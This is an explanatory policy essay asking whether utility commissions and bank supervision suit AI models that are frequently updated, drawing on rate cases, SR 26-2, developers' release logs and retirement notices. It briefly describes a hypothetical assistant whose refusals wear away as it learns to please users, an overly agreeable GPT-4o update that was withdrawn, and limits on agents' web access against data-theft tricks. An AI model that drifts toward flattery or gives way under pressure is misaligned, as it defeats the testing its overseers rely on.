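# Whether accountability regimes built for slow, stable services fit continuously updated AI models

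## How utilities and banks are overseen, and how AI models change

An accountability regime is the set of duties, reports, inspections and penalties through which a company answers to a public authority. In the United States, electric utilities and large banks operate under two of the most demanding regimes. A utility cannot raise its prices until a state commission agrees, and a very large bank has a team of government examiners assigned to it year-round. Some writers on AI policy want to borrow from these arrangements for frontier developers, the companies that build frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached). A few would place examiners inside those companies. Others think the industries are too different for this to work. Much of the disagreement is about how fast the products change. Electricity supply changes little from one year to the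 next, while an AI company may replace its best model several times in that period.

### Utility commissions

A local electricity network is normally a monopoly because a second set of wires down the same street would be wasteful. In return for the monopoly, the utility accepts duties under its licence. It must serve everyone in its territory who applies and pays, on published terms, and it cannot stop serving a district because it is unprofitable.

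A state utility commission, usually of three to five members, oversees the utility, according to the State of Oklahoma's *Rate Cases and the Ratemaking Process*. The commission approves a tariff, the document that lists the utility's prices and conditions, and the utility must follow it until the commission approves another. Commissions also set service standards, such as voltage limits, rules for cutting off customers who have not paid, and targets for the number and length of outages. Utilities report results against these targets, often as the average number of minutes a customer went without power in a year.

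To change its prices, a utility starts a rate case, which is much like a lawsuit. According to the Public Service Commission of Wisconsin's *Overview of the Rate Case Process*, the utility files an application with detailed financial information, the commission's staff analyse it and develop alternatives, and the commission takes comments and holds hearings. In Illinois, the first filing includes hundreds of pages of testimony and accounting schedules, according to the Citizens Utility Board, a consumer group. Other parties can join the case, demand documents and cross-examine the company's witnesses, and in Indiana a separate state agency argues the consumers' side. An Indiana administrative law judge then drafts an order for the commissioners to vote on. According to the Arkansas Public Service Commission's *The Rate Case Process*, the test is whether the increase is "just and reasonable".

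A utility rate case usually takes most of a year. South Carolina is faster, with a six-month deadline for its commission to rule, though a utility may file only once every 12 months, according to the South Carolina Office of Regulatory Staff's *FAQS (Rate Case Process)*. The Montana Public Service Commission typically takes nine months, and Illinois law allows eleven. Indiana's commission has 300 days in most cases and can take 60 more, according to the State of Indiana's *Case Timeline*. The state gives the usual length as 10 to 12 months.

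These figures come from disputes about money. They show how long prior approval (a rule that a change may not take effect until a regulator agrees to it) takes when every affected party has a right to be heard, and a safety review need not take as long. Prior approval covers only part of a utility's work. Many states require it for a large new power plant, but a company can replace a transformer or reroute a line after a storm without a hearing.

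### Bank examiners

A bank needs a charter to open and permission to merge, but it sets most of its own prices and can introduce most new products without a public hearing. The government instead relies on supervision, in which officials may demand non-public information and use judgment about when to intervene. The main federal supervisors are the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

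How closely regulators watch a bank depends on its size. They typically examine a small bank once every 12 to 18 months. The top tier consists of eight banks, which together held $16.7 trillion in assets at the end of 2025. The Federal Reserve assigns each of these a team of 15 to 20 examiners who work on that bank alone, according to its *Approaches to Bank Supervision*, last updated in April 2023. Each bank undergoes about 27 examinations of its own a year and about 20 "horizontal" ones, which cover one topic across several banks at once. The horizontal count is probably lower now, since the Federal Reserve moved to smaller and more selective reviews in 2026. Examiners also meet with management often, sometimes daily. Some regulators work permanently in the offices of certain large banks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Bank Regulation*.

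Between examinations, examiners read the regulatory reports, internal audits and management papers that banks send them, and use these to decide what to examine next. The New York Fed, which supervises many of the largest banks, combines this reading with on-site and off-site examinations, following a plan it draws up for each company.

When examiners find a serious fault, they send the bank's managers and board a "matter requiring attention" or, if the bank must act quickly, a "matter requiring immediate attention". It describes the deficiency and what the bank's practice would look like without it. If the fault is grave enough, supervisors can lower the bank's rating or bring an enforcement action, which may end in a binding order. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments*, the eight largest banks had 121 such matters open at the end of 2025, or about 15 each. The findings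 and ratings are confidential, so the public sees totals and usually learns about a particular bank's problems only when a formal order follows.

Supervisors' judgment also changes with the people in charge. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve began reviewing all its outstanding safety-and-soundness findings, and it closed or downgraded those that did not fit a newer standard centred on material financial risk. This did not require a vote by a legislature, and the same flexibility lets examiners take up new subjects quickly. By July 2026 every routine examination by the OCC or the Federal Reserve included some discussion of the bank's use of AI, according to *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026), which relies on a Reuters report with unnamed sources. Examiners asked who could shut a system down, how staff reviewed its output, and whether the bank could leave a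 vendor whose system had failed. They had no AI rulebook and used their existing powers over risk models and outside suppliers. So far they have mostly gathered facts rather than required particular practices, so it is hard to say how much effect the questions have had.

Some parts of bank supervision are slow. Michael Hsu, who headed the OCC as Acting Comptroller until February 2025, wrote in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) that an examination can occupy up to a dozen people for six to twelve weeks. Supervisors traditionally set their priorities once a year and carried most of them over from the year before. In his view, this approach worked reasonably well because banking changed little for a long time, but the approach no longer works well enough.

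### Before, during and after

The two regimes share few procedures, but their tools fall into the same three groups according to when they act.

| When it acts | Electric utility | Large bank |
|---|---|---|
| Before a change | Licence to serve; approval of prices and terms | Charter; approval of mergers |
| During operation | Service standards; outage and financial reports | Regular reports; standing team; examinations; ratings; private findings |
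| After harm | Fines; costs that the utility may not pass on to customers; refunds or bill credits | Fines; enforcement orders; repayment of customers |

These groups overlap. Supervisors can issue an enforcement order before anyone has lost money, and many orders serve to correct a bank's conduct as much as to punish it. The division is still useful because a fast-changing product creates a different problem for each group. Approval before a change makes the company wait. Monitoring doesn't delay the company, but the examiner's knowledge can go out of date. Penalties and compensation require someone to establish, perhaps months later, what the product was doing on the day of the harm.

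Utility and bank regulators also differ in emphasis. A utility commission's best-known power is in the top row, while a bank supervisor does most of its work in the middle row. A proposal to regulate AI companies "like utilities" may therefore have little in common with one to regulate them "like banks".

### What changes in an AI model

The core of a frontier model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model gives useful output. Customers use a larger system built around those weights, and the developer can change that system in at least five places. An update is any such change to a system already in use.

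The deepest change is new pretraining, in which the developer trains a model on an enormous body of text and other data, producing an entirely new set of weights. A less extensive change is to train an existing model further. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to adjust the weights towards acceptable behaviour. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers do this in large batches before deployment, and that a user's praise in a chat has no effect on the weights. A developer can also train a released model further and replace it with the new version.

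The remaining changes do not alter the weights. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the model receives at the start of every conversation. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses one in its apps to supply current information and encourage certain behaviour, and revises it periodically. These revisions do not apply to customers who connect to Claude through the programming interface, so two people can use the same weights on the same day under different instructions. Anthropic's *System prompts* includes only one version, used in some chats with web search turned off, and the company does not publish the others.

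Safeguards are programs and rules outside the model, such as a classifier that blocks some requests and answers. Connected tools let the model take actions such as searching the web, running code, controlling a browser or joining a meeting. A new tool can matter more than a modest change to the weights, because it lets the system carry out actions it could previously only describe.

Some of these changes are easy to miss from outside. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a new system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant on 22 January 2026 and an update to the style and quality of the model's answers on 10 February, both under an unchanged name. OpenAI described what users would notice in the February update but did not state whether it had altered the weights. On 10 January, it had also accidentally reduced the time that another model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, spent on problems in its "Extended" setting. It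 restored the old level 25 days later, on 4 February. Because the fault was in a setting, a reviewer who had tested only the weights would have had no reason to find it.

Other kinds of faults have been found faster. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too agreeable, four days after announcing a round of improvements. In June 2025 it withdrew a version of o4-mini after less than a week, when automated monitoring detected a rise in flagged content. In both cases OpenAI itself found the problem after release and decided how to respond.

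### One developer's year

Anthropic keeps a dated public log, the *Claude Platform release notes*, which makes its pace of change easier to follow than most developers'. The table draws on the entries from December 2025 to 9 November 2026. It lists every model launch in that period and some changes to models and tools already in service.

| Month | New models | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | None | Retirement of Haiku 3.5 announced (19th) |
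| January 2026 | None | Opus 3 retired (5th) |
| February | Opus 4.6 (5th); Sonnet 4.6 (17th) | Sonnet 3.7 and Haiku 3.5 retired (19th) |
| March | None | Much longer inputs become standard for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 (13th) |
| April | Mythos Preview, by invitation (7th); Opus 4.7 (16th) | Hosted service for running Claude as an agent opens for testing (8th); Haiku 3 retired (20th) |
| May | Opus 4.8 (28th) | Teams of several agents open for testing (6th) |
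| June | Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 (9th); Sonnet 5 (30th) | Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 retired (15th) |
| July | Opus 5 (24th) | Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 restored (1st) |
| August | None | Opus 4.1 retired (5th); browser-control tool added for five released models (19th) |
| September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1st); Opus 5.5 (22nd); Sonnet 5.5 (28th) | Automatic check on agents' use of tools (10th) |
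| October | Haiku 5.5 (7th) | Limits on which web addresses hosted agents may open (7th) |
| November, to the 9th | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9th) | Text watermark listed for three older models (3rd) |

That makes 13 launch dates between 5 February and 9 November, or one every 23 days on average. The spacing was uneven, with seven weeks between Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview and six days between Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Not every launch advanced the state of the art. Haiku models are built for speed and high volume, and the Mythos models went only to approved organisations. But the Opus line went through five versions in under eight months.

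AI models change quickly compared with the pace of utility and bank oversight. Anthropic released Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025 and retired it on 5 August 2026, so the model was in service for about as long as an Indiana rate case takes. A bank examination of six to twelve weeks would overlap with two to four model launches. The comparison has limits, because bank examiners study how a company manages risk, which need not change when a new model appears.

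A model's version number is a poor guide to how much the model has changed. Anthropic does not state in the log whether a given release came from new pretraining or from further training of an earlier model. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 5 each arrived with a new tokenizer, the component that cuts text into the units a model reads, which suggests extensive retraining but does not prove it. Rules that sort updates by risk would need a more reliable basis than a release's name.

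The right-hand column shows changes that need no new model. The browser tool of 19 August gave five released models a new way to act on websites. The October limit instead restricted hosted agents, which can now open only web addresses that have already appeared in their session. This makes it harder for an attacker to trick an agent into sending data out. Both changes altered what a customer's system could do without changing the model's name.

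### Whether deployed models learn from use

"Continuously updated" could mean that a model's weights change as people use it, not just that new versions are released often. Deployed frontier models do not appear to work this way. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate and deploy. Developers use feedback to train later versions, but the deployed version does not learn from its conversations. As of early December 2026, no frontier developer is publicly known to have stopped freezing a model's weights before deployment.

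Memory features can give the opposite impression. Since 25 August 2026, Claude's memory has worked across ordinary chats and Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer office tasks, and it is on by default for individual plans. Anthropic's *Release notes* describe a list of remembered items that users can edit or delete. The model reads these items as text. A user can remove one that causes trouble, whereas nobody has a reliable way to remove a single bad lesson from a model's weights.

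The closest thing to an exception is Composer, a coding model from Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI built in. Cursor says it turns users' reactions to Composer into training data and can produce a new checkpoint, a saved version of the weights, every five hours. For an earlier model that completes lines of code, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and gather the data for the next step. Composer is a specialized model built on Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, so it is not a frontier model in the usual sense, but it is close. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, put Composer 2.5 level at coding with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both leading models in the spring of 2026. Cursor still produces separate versions, but so quickly that no outside body could test each one by hand before the next replaced it.

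Frozen weights matter to oversight because they give testers a fixed model to evaluate. If a government institute checks whether a model can help with biological weapons, the result applies to those weights until the developer replaces them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's essay describes what would happen if the weights weren't frozen. Suppose a coding assistant learns from whatever satisfies its users. Most people who argue with a refusal have honest reasons, so the assistant gradually learns to give way, and after some months the original test of its refusals no longer reflects how it behaves. One-off audits and published model descriptions would also become outdated.

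For now the problem is milder because a model's weights stay fixed between releases, but the instructions, safeguards and tools around them may still change. A test of the whole system can therefore become outdated before the model is replaced. A utility's tariff and a bank's examination report also describe conditions on a certain date, and regulators rely on them afterwards because they expect those conditions to last, or expect to be told when they change. The question for each oversight mechanism, whether it acts before a change, during operation or after harm, is therefore whether it depends on the service staying the same between inspections.

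## The case that these regimes do not fit AI models

Critics of borrowing from utilities and banks argue that the older regimes rely on features of electricity and banking that frontier models lack. At full strength, the argument runs like this:

1. A regulator can hold a company to account through approvals, examinations and orders only if it can tell when the service has failed, can rely on a finding until its next inspection, and can see enough of the service to make a finding at all.
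2. Electricity supply and banking meet these conditions well enough.
3. Frontier models meet none of them.
4. Utility and bank regulation therefore cannot hold frontier developers to account, and a certificate would describe a product that may no longer exist.

Frontier models have no unit of failure comparable to those used for electricity and banking. Everyone agrees on what a power cut is, and a commission can compare this year's minutes without power with last year's. Banks are harder to judge, but their failures can be measured in money. A bank is insolvent when its losses exceed its capital, the owners' funds that absorb losses. For a frontier model, an assessor can count how often it gives harmful answers to a set of test questions. But there is no accepted way to estimate from that count the chance that someone will use the model to attack a hospital's computers, and no agreement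 on how small that chance should be.

A finding about a power line or a loan book usually stays true for months, but at the pace of Anthropic's releases in 2026, a finding about its best model could be out of date within weeks.

Outsiders can also check the older services directly. An engineer can measure the voltage at a customer's house, and an examiner can open a loan file and see whether the borrower has paid. Nobody can reliably tell from a frontier model's weights how it will respond to a given request, so testers have to try many requests and generalise from the answers.

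These problems are worse in combination. Regulators could inspect a fast-changing model more often if it were easy to inspect, and they could spend a year studying an opaque model if it were stable. When a model is both opaque and fast-changing, the study may be out of date before it is finished, and without an agreed measure of failure, the developer and the regulator can still dispute its findings.

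The argument's weakest point is its opening premise, which treats helpful conditions as necessary ones. A regulator can order a company to keep records, report accidents or repair a known fault even without a general measure of failure. Defenders of bank supervision also reply that it exists to oversee firms that keep changing. The argument is strongest against approval before release, which depends on the product staying as it was when approved. It is weaker against monitoring during operation, which one prominent critic of pre-release approval would rely on.

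### Stoica's proposal

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (2026) that regulators should judge AI systems mainly by what they do in use. Fortune published the essay on 27 May, when the Trump administration was reportedly considering new controls on the release of AI models. More than 60 of the president's allies had just urged him to adopt testing and approval before release, and he had then postponed signing an executive order that would have increased oversight.

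Stoica mainly argues that nobody can specify a general-purpose system's behaviour in advance. To certify such a system, a regulator would have to foresee the harmful tasks people might give it, the tools it might use and the settings it might work in. He calls this practically impossible, and asks how anyone could predict what a system will do with a tool that did not exist when the regulator certified it. In August 2026, Anthropic added a browser-control tool to models it had already released, which is roughly such a case.

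Stoica makes a similar complaint about the European Union's AI Act. Before selling a "high-risk" system in the EU, a developer must document that it meets requirements for accuracy, robustness and data governance, judged against an intended purpose fixed at the start. He acknowledges that the Act also requires monitoring after release, but thinks it still emphasizes the stage before sale.

He proposes replacing one-time certification with what he calls an AI Safety Management System. Testing before release would remain as a baseline, but independent assessors would also observe how AI systems behave in real use for as long as the systems operate. Duties would grow with a system's impact, autonomy and exposure to the public. Companies that monitored in good faith, disclosed incidents and fixed faults quickly would get some legal protection. Conduct that is illegal for a human would stay illegal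 when an AI system carried it out or enabled it, and regulation would not go beyond that boundary.

That boundary is hard to reconcile with the rest of the plan. The law does not require ordinary people to submit to continuous independent assessment, so requiring it of developers would already go beyond the rules for human conduct. Stoica also doesn't say whether a bad result in the baseline tests would stop a release. If it would, he has kept a form of prior approval and disagrees with its supporters only about how much weight to give it.

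Stoica has business interests in the outcome. He is co-founder and executive chairman of Arena, which ranks AI models using people's comparisons of their answers, and of Databricks and Anyscale, which sell software for building and running AI systems. A rule requiring the continuous independent assessment he recommends could bring work to Arena, and lighter controls before release could help the customers of Databricks and Anyscale. His argument about unforeseen tools does not depend on these interests.

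### The comparison with human conduct

Stoica writes that every person is capable of crime, yet governments punish criminal acts and do not imprison everyone as a precaution. He wants the same approach for AI. But keeping a product off the market is much milder than imprisoning a person, who has rights that a product lacks. Pre-release approval is more like licensing. A surgeon must qualify before operating on anyone, and Stoica himself cites driving and medicine as activities that combine qualifications with later accountability. The comparison with people therefore supports checks both before and after release.

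A surgeon's licence can last for years because a surgeon who passes an examination in June is much the same surgeon in July. A deployed AI system changes more, so an early test is less useful for a model than for a surgeon, and continued observation is more useful.

Other differences weaken Stoica's argument. A surgeon treats one patient at a time, whereas a fault in a model's weights is present in every copy, so thousands of people may encounter it before an assessor notices. Punishment works on people partly because they fear it, but fining or jailing a model makes no sense, so the law has to act on the developer, the business that deploys the model or the person using it. Stoica writes of responsibility and a duty of care but does not divide them among these parties. That division would matter a great deal where one company trained the model, another gave it tools and a customer told it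 what to do.

The most serious difficulty is harm that nobody can reverse or compensate. Liability works by making the responsible party pay, which helps the victims and gives companies a reason to be careful. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, no payment would undo the deaths, and the claims could exceed the developer's assets. Beyond that point, the prospect of greater liability gives the developer no extra reason for care. Observation after release has a similar limit. It works well for faults that appear often and do little damage each time, such as the excessive agreeableness of OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update. But the first clear sign of a catastrophic fault may be the catastrophe itself, and a developer that has published its model's weights cannot recall them.

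Monitoring could still catch failed attempts and near misses, so it has some value even against rare disasters. But Stoica's point about unforeseeable behaviour doesn't rule out testing for the abilities that could cause them. A tester does not need to imagine every use of a model to find out whether it can give expert help with a dangerous virus. The tester is checking for one ability, which exists before anyone misuses it. Testers can miss abilities, and they may not work fast enough. But when harm is irreversible, a model's capability may be the only warning a regulator gets in time, and Stoica treats capability as the wrong target.

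### The banking agencies leave out generative AI

US bank regulators have provided the strongest institutional evidence that existing methods fit AI models badly. For 15 years they had guidance on "model risk", the danger that a bank loses money or makes poor decisions by relying on a model. Such models are usually statistical tools, such as one that estimates how likely a borrower is to default. The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued the guidance, known as SR 11-7, in April 2011, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017.

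The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) links SR 11-7 to banks' growing use of models, which changes in capital rules had encouraged. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* stresses the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, banks had relied on models that underestimated how much losses would coincide in a crash.

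On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It mentions generative AI (which produces text, images or code) and agentic AI (which takes actions towards a goal) in only one footnote. The agencies call them "novel and rapidly evolving" and therefore "not within the scope of this guidance." Other kinds of AI remain in scope, along with traditional statistical models. The agencies have long experience of overseeing models, but they excluded the type that includes frontier models when they rewrote their main document on the subject.

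### What validation requires

Under SR 26-2, a bank generally validates a model before first using it, checking whether it performs as expected and what its limits are. If an urgent business need makes that impossible, the bank can start using it earlier but should pay more attention to its limitations, for example by restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. The agencies also want "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get the model changed.

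Validation includes reviewing the model's design, which the agencies call its conceptual soundness. The bank assesses and documents the main design choices, the assumptions, the selection of data and the developers' tests. For a model that predicts loan defaults, a reviewer might ask whether the data include a recession. This work requires knowing how the model was built. The model can change, but a substantially new version needs a new assessment. A bank that rents a frontier model may not know what data went into it, or how one version differs from the next.

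Outcomes analysis, in which the bank compares the model's outputs with what later happened, depends much more on stability. If the model predicted that 3 percent of a group of borrowers would default within a year, the bank waits a year and counts the defaults. Claude Opus 4.1 was in service for exactly a year, so a bank that had used it for such predictions would have received the first full results on the day it was retired. Another problem would remain even if models changed slowly. SR 26-2 defines a model as a method that produces "quantitative estimates", but a drafted letter or a conversation with a customer often has no later number to compare it with.

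In ongoing monitoring, the bank checks whether a model in use still meets expectations as the bank's products, clients and markets change. It may adjust or rebuild a model that has deteriorated. This procedure mostly allows for change in the world around the model. If a vendor replaces the model while the market is changing, a drop in performance could come from the market, the new version or both.

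Yet the guidance is more flexible than these weak points suggest. The agencies list the "frequency and scope of model changes" among the factors that affect when and how a bank validates a model. Where evaluating a model's theory is impractical, they suggest using measures of interpretability or comparing the model with others. They recognise that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods, but say the principles still apply. They also ask banks to consider how models depend on one another, which matters when one AI agent passes its output to the next.

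According to Sullivan & Cromwell, SR 11-7 called for banks to review each model at least once a year, whereas SR 26-2 sets no schedule. The agencies could therefore have kept generative AI in scope and let banks review it more often. They may have thought the kind of output it produces was as much of an obstacle as the speed of change, although the only reasons they gave were novelty and rapid evolution.

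### What banks must still do

Banks still have to manage the risks of generative AI. In the footnote that excludes it from the guidance, the agencies write that a bank's own risk management and governance practices "should guide" the controls on any tool the guidance does not cover. In another footnote, they warn that poor model risk management can still lead to supervisory action if it results in a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound" practice. Sullivan & Cromwell conclude that generative and agentic AI remain subject to the general expectations for banks. The opinion piece in American Banker predicts that examiners will ask each bank how it tests and monitors its AI agents and who challenges the results.

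It is less clear how hard examiners can press banks. On 27 August 2026 the OCC (2026) announced a joint final rule on unsafe or unsound practices and on matters requiring attention, the private findings that examiners send to banks. Its stated aim was to focus on the most significant risks. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap recent policies that raise the threshold for examiners to criticize banks, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks.

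According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the notice that accompanied the new guidance, the agencies also planned to gather more evidence by issuing a request for information "in the near future". It would cover model risk in general and banks' use of generative and agentic AI in particular. The consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned on 9 July. By early December there was no public sign that the agencies had issued it.

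Regulators have meanwhile written new material for examiners. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state bank regulators published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examining AI in September. State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks. On 4 November the OCC (2026) issued an examiners' guide titled *Super Intelligence: Supervisory Framework*. Despite its title, the guide covers what most people call AI, and the OCC describes it as more applicable to the generative and agentic AI that SR 26-2 leaves out.

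The OCC's framework sorts uses of AI by what could go wrong, how much authority the bank has given the system and how closely people supervise it, and puts less weight on technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may therefore pose more risk than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This partly avoids the problem of fast-changing models, because a bank can classify a use by its consequences and keep that classification when a slightly better model arrives.

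The framework also deals with updates directly. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, a bank may reassess a use after a material change and may adapt its model-risk work to the rate of change and to its reliance on "continuously updated models". Reversibility is one factor that can decide how much human involvement a use needs. The framework is entirely optional for banks, however, and it is too new for anyone to know whether examiners using it will find serious faults. The OCC calls it a "living document" and intends to revise it regularly.

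### How much the exclusion proves

The exclusion suggests that one piece of guidance does not fit generative AI, but it is much weaker evidence that no supervision can. The agencies kept their general powers over banks' use of the technology, and within seven months the OCC had written a guide for examining that use. The phrase "rapidly evolving" also describes a whole field of technology. It is a reason to expect guidance to date quickly, because technology tends to change faster than the rules that govern it, which scholars call the pacing problem. A rule can go out of date even if no individual model is ever updated, and regulators can respond by revising the rule.

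Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, explained the decision in similar terms. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, a speech given on 27 April 2026 and published on 1 May, Bowman (2026) said that supervisors had gradually stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose and that new technologies "may require a different approach". She cited Anthropic's Mythos, a model that is good at finding security flaws, as an example of how fast AI capabilities can advance. She concluded that this speed "reinforces the need for adaptable supervisory guidance and expectations". She left open which parts of model risk management should apply to AI, and expected banks' other risk practices to cover AI in the meantime.

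Bowman also wanted supervision to leave more room for innovation, and SR 26-2 loosened the treatment of ordinary models too. The agencies narrowed the definition of a model, aimed the guidance mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets, and stated that failure to follow it would not lead to supervisory criticism. The exclusion of generative AI was therefore part of a wider move away from detailed guidance, so it is hard to tell how much it reflected a technical judgment about AI. The exclusion also removed no binding requirement, because the guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers.

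Banks had not generally called the old approach unworkable. In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group, asked for clarifications that would make it easier to adopt AI, but still described SR 11-7 as "an effective foundation" for managing model risk as banks brought AI into their operations. The group had an interest in lighter rules, so its praise for the existing ones carries some weight. The American Banker piece supports removing a framework that does not fit large language models, but warns that removing it without a replacement is dangerous.

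All of this evidence concerns companies that use AI models. The agencies define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", whereas the worst harms from a frontier model could fall on people who have no dealings with its developer. A bank has little information about a model it rents, but an examiner working inside the developer with legal powers could ask for the training records, the results of internal tests and a list of every change since the last visit. That access would remove much of the secrecy that makes the model hard for a bank to validate, though it would not let the examiner reliably predict the model's behaviour from its weights, which the developer's own staff cannot do either.

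## The case for utility duties that do not depend on a stable service

A utility's duty to serve everyone on published terms concerns how the company treats its customers, so a regulator can enforce it without predicting what the product will do. Several writers argue that AI companies should owe such duties, or at least that governments should regulate them as utilities.

### Why treat AI companies as utilities

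The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues in *Are AI companies and digital platforms etc new utilities?* that they are, because of their size and reach. She compares their position with the concentration of wealth and power in the late nineteenth century. She writes that electricity and telephone companies could also have spread across borders, but governments kept them national. AI companies already operate across borders, so she wants willing governments to sign treaties that would share out revenue from the companies and penalise those that ignore agreed rules. In an addendum of 17 May 2026, she proposes that the companies get stable law and costs in return.

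Bryson's argument does not depend on how fast models change. But it is of little help in choosing rules for AI, because she lists no duties towards customers and thinks her ideas apply equally to finance, pharmaceuticals and consultancies.

The legal paper *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (Narechania, 2022) argues that machine learning has the cost structure of a classic utility. A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply it more cheaply than several. Training a model is expensive but answering one more question is cheap, so the average cost per answer falls as use grows. A second company that trains its own model has to pay the training expense again. The first company in a market also collects data from its users that later rivals lack.

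In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) extend the argument to the whole supply chain, which they divide into chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate cloud computing, and Nvidia had 80 to 95 percent of the market for the graphics chips used in AI. Models may change every few weeks, but the industry's structure changes slowly, so regulators can foresee the harms of concentration now. Waiting is also risky. Early on, regulators know too little about a technology to act, and by the time they know enough, the industry is powerful enough to stop them, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma.

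Customers' dependence on a provider is a further reason for utility duties, even where the provider has no monopoly. A business that has written its instructions and tests around one model must redo much of that work to switch providers. Frequent change strengthens this reason, because customers must do the work again each time a provider retires a model.

### Equal access and fair prices

An equal-access rule would require a developer to sell its models to any business that pays and follows the published terms, and to treat competitors' products like its own. Suppose a company sells a legal research tool built on a developer's model, and the developer sells a similar tool. A regulator would compare which models each tool could use on a given day, at what price and with what request limits. That comparison works for any version of the model. Updates create more chances to cheat, because the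 developer could give its own tool each new model a few weeks early, but the regulator would see this in dated access records.

Enforcement would also be difficult. Narechania and Sitaraman concede that a regulator must either monitor particular practices or wait for complaints, and that a business may be afraid to report a supplier it depends on. Safety limits on access are another complication. Anthropic offers its Mythos models only to approved organisations, and OpenAI is retiring a cybersecurity model and tells its users to move to the most capable one "available to you". A regulator could accept such limits if the developer published its criteria and applied them consistently. But somebody would have to judge whether the criteria were necessary, and a model with new abilities could require a new judgment.

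One check on prices is whether the developer charges the prices it has publicly filed, as a utility must under its tariff. Comparing bills with the filed prices is easy, however often the models change.

Deciding whether the listed price is fair is much harder. A utility commission allows prices that cover costs and give a reasonable return on capital. To set such a price for a model, it would have to spread the training cost over the model's working life and separate out the cost of research that also benefited later models. A rate case could last for most of that working life. Prices are also hard to compare between versions, because developers charge by the token and a new tokenizer can cut the same text into more tokens, which raises the bill even if the price per token stays the same. A limit on the whole company's profit would still apply after updates. But *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*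 (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes frontier developers as operating at a significant loss, so the limit would currently do little.

### Separate businesses and public accounts

Separation rules keep a company out of certain lines of business. The Hepburn Act of 1906 stopped American railways from carrying most goods they had a stake in, so they had less reason to favour their own freight. Narechania and Sitaraman would apply the idea mainly to cloud computing, by separating it from models and applications. A cloud company could then no longer favour its own model over one from a rival that rents its computers. The regulator would need to know which businesses the company owned, and model updates do not change that.

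A separation between models and applications would be harder to maintain. Anthropic's browser-control tool, for example, gave released models a function that another company could have sold as a separate product. A ban on developers selling applications would have to define "application", and regulators would have to revise the definition as models took over more functions.

Narechania and Sitaraman call for filed prices but not for fuller public accounts. A duty closer to that of electric utilities would also cover costs, revenue and payments between the company's divisions. Auditors could check these against contracts and payment records however often the models changed. Company-wide totals would be more reliable than the reported cost of any one model, because dividing research costs among versions takes considerable judgment. The accounts would also help enforce equal access by showing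 whether the developer's own applications got its models for less than the list price.

### A quality standard

A voltage limit means the same thing whichever power station supplies the current. A quality standard for AI models would need a measure that still worked for the next version, but AI tests soon stop being useful. Goldstein and Salib note that models regularly reach near-perfect scores on benchmarks, which makes the benchmarks useless for comparing them.

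A standard based on average performance could also miss losses for some customers. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes Ted Sanders of OpenAI, who said that every new model will inevitably do worse than the old one on some customers' tasks, especially where those customers had adapted their instructions to the old model's quirks. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum reports that a newer version of a voice model did worse in languages other than English.

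Some measures carry over between versions, such as hours of outage, response times and the share of requests that fail. They resemble the figures electric utilities already report, but they don't measure the quality of the answers. Customers' own tests are probably the most useful for that. A regulator could require the developer to run the old and new models side by side long enough for customers to compare them. In practice, this would be a duty to give notice.

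### When a developer retires a model

On 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions from its API on 14 January 2027. Its published policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. It gave three months for these models and listed no reason for the shorter notice. It is unclear whether the six-month rule predates the announcement, but by 30 October a user had objected on OpenAI's forum to a shutdown "without required notice". The thread had about 200 views and no replies, so it does not show widespread opposition.

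Notice periods vary widely, even for the same model. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's announcements, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1* (2026).

| Model | Where customers used it | Notice | End of access | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | Anthropic's interface | 30 June 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 189 |
| GPT-4o | ChatGPT | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 |
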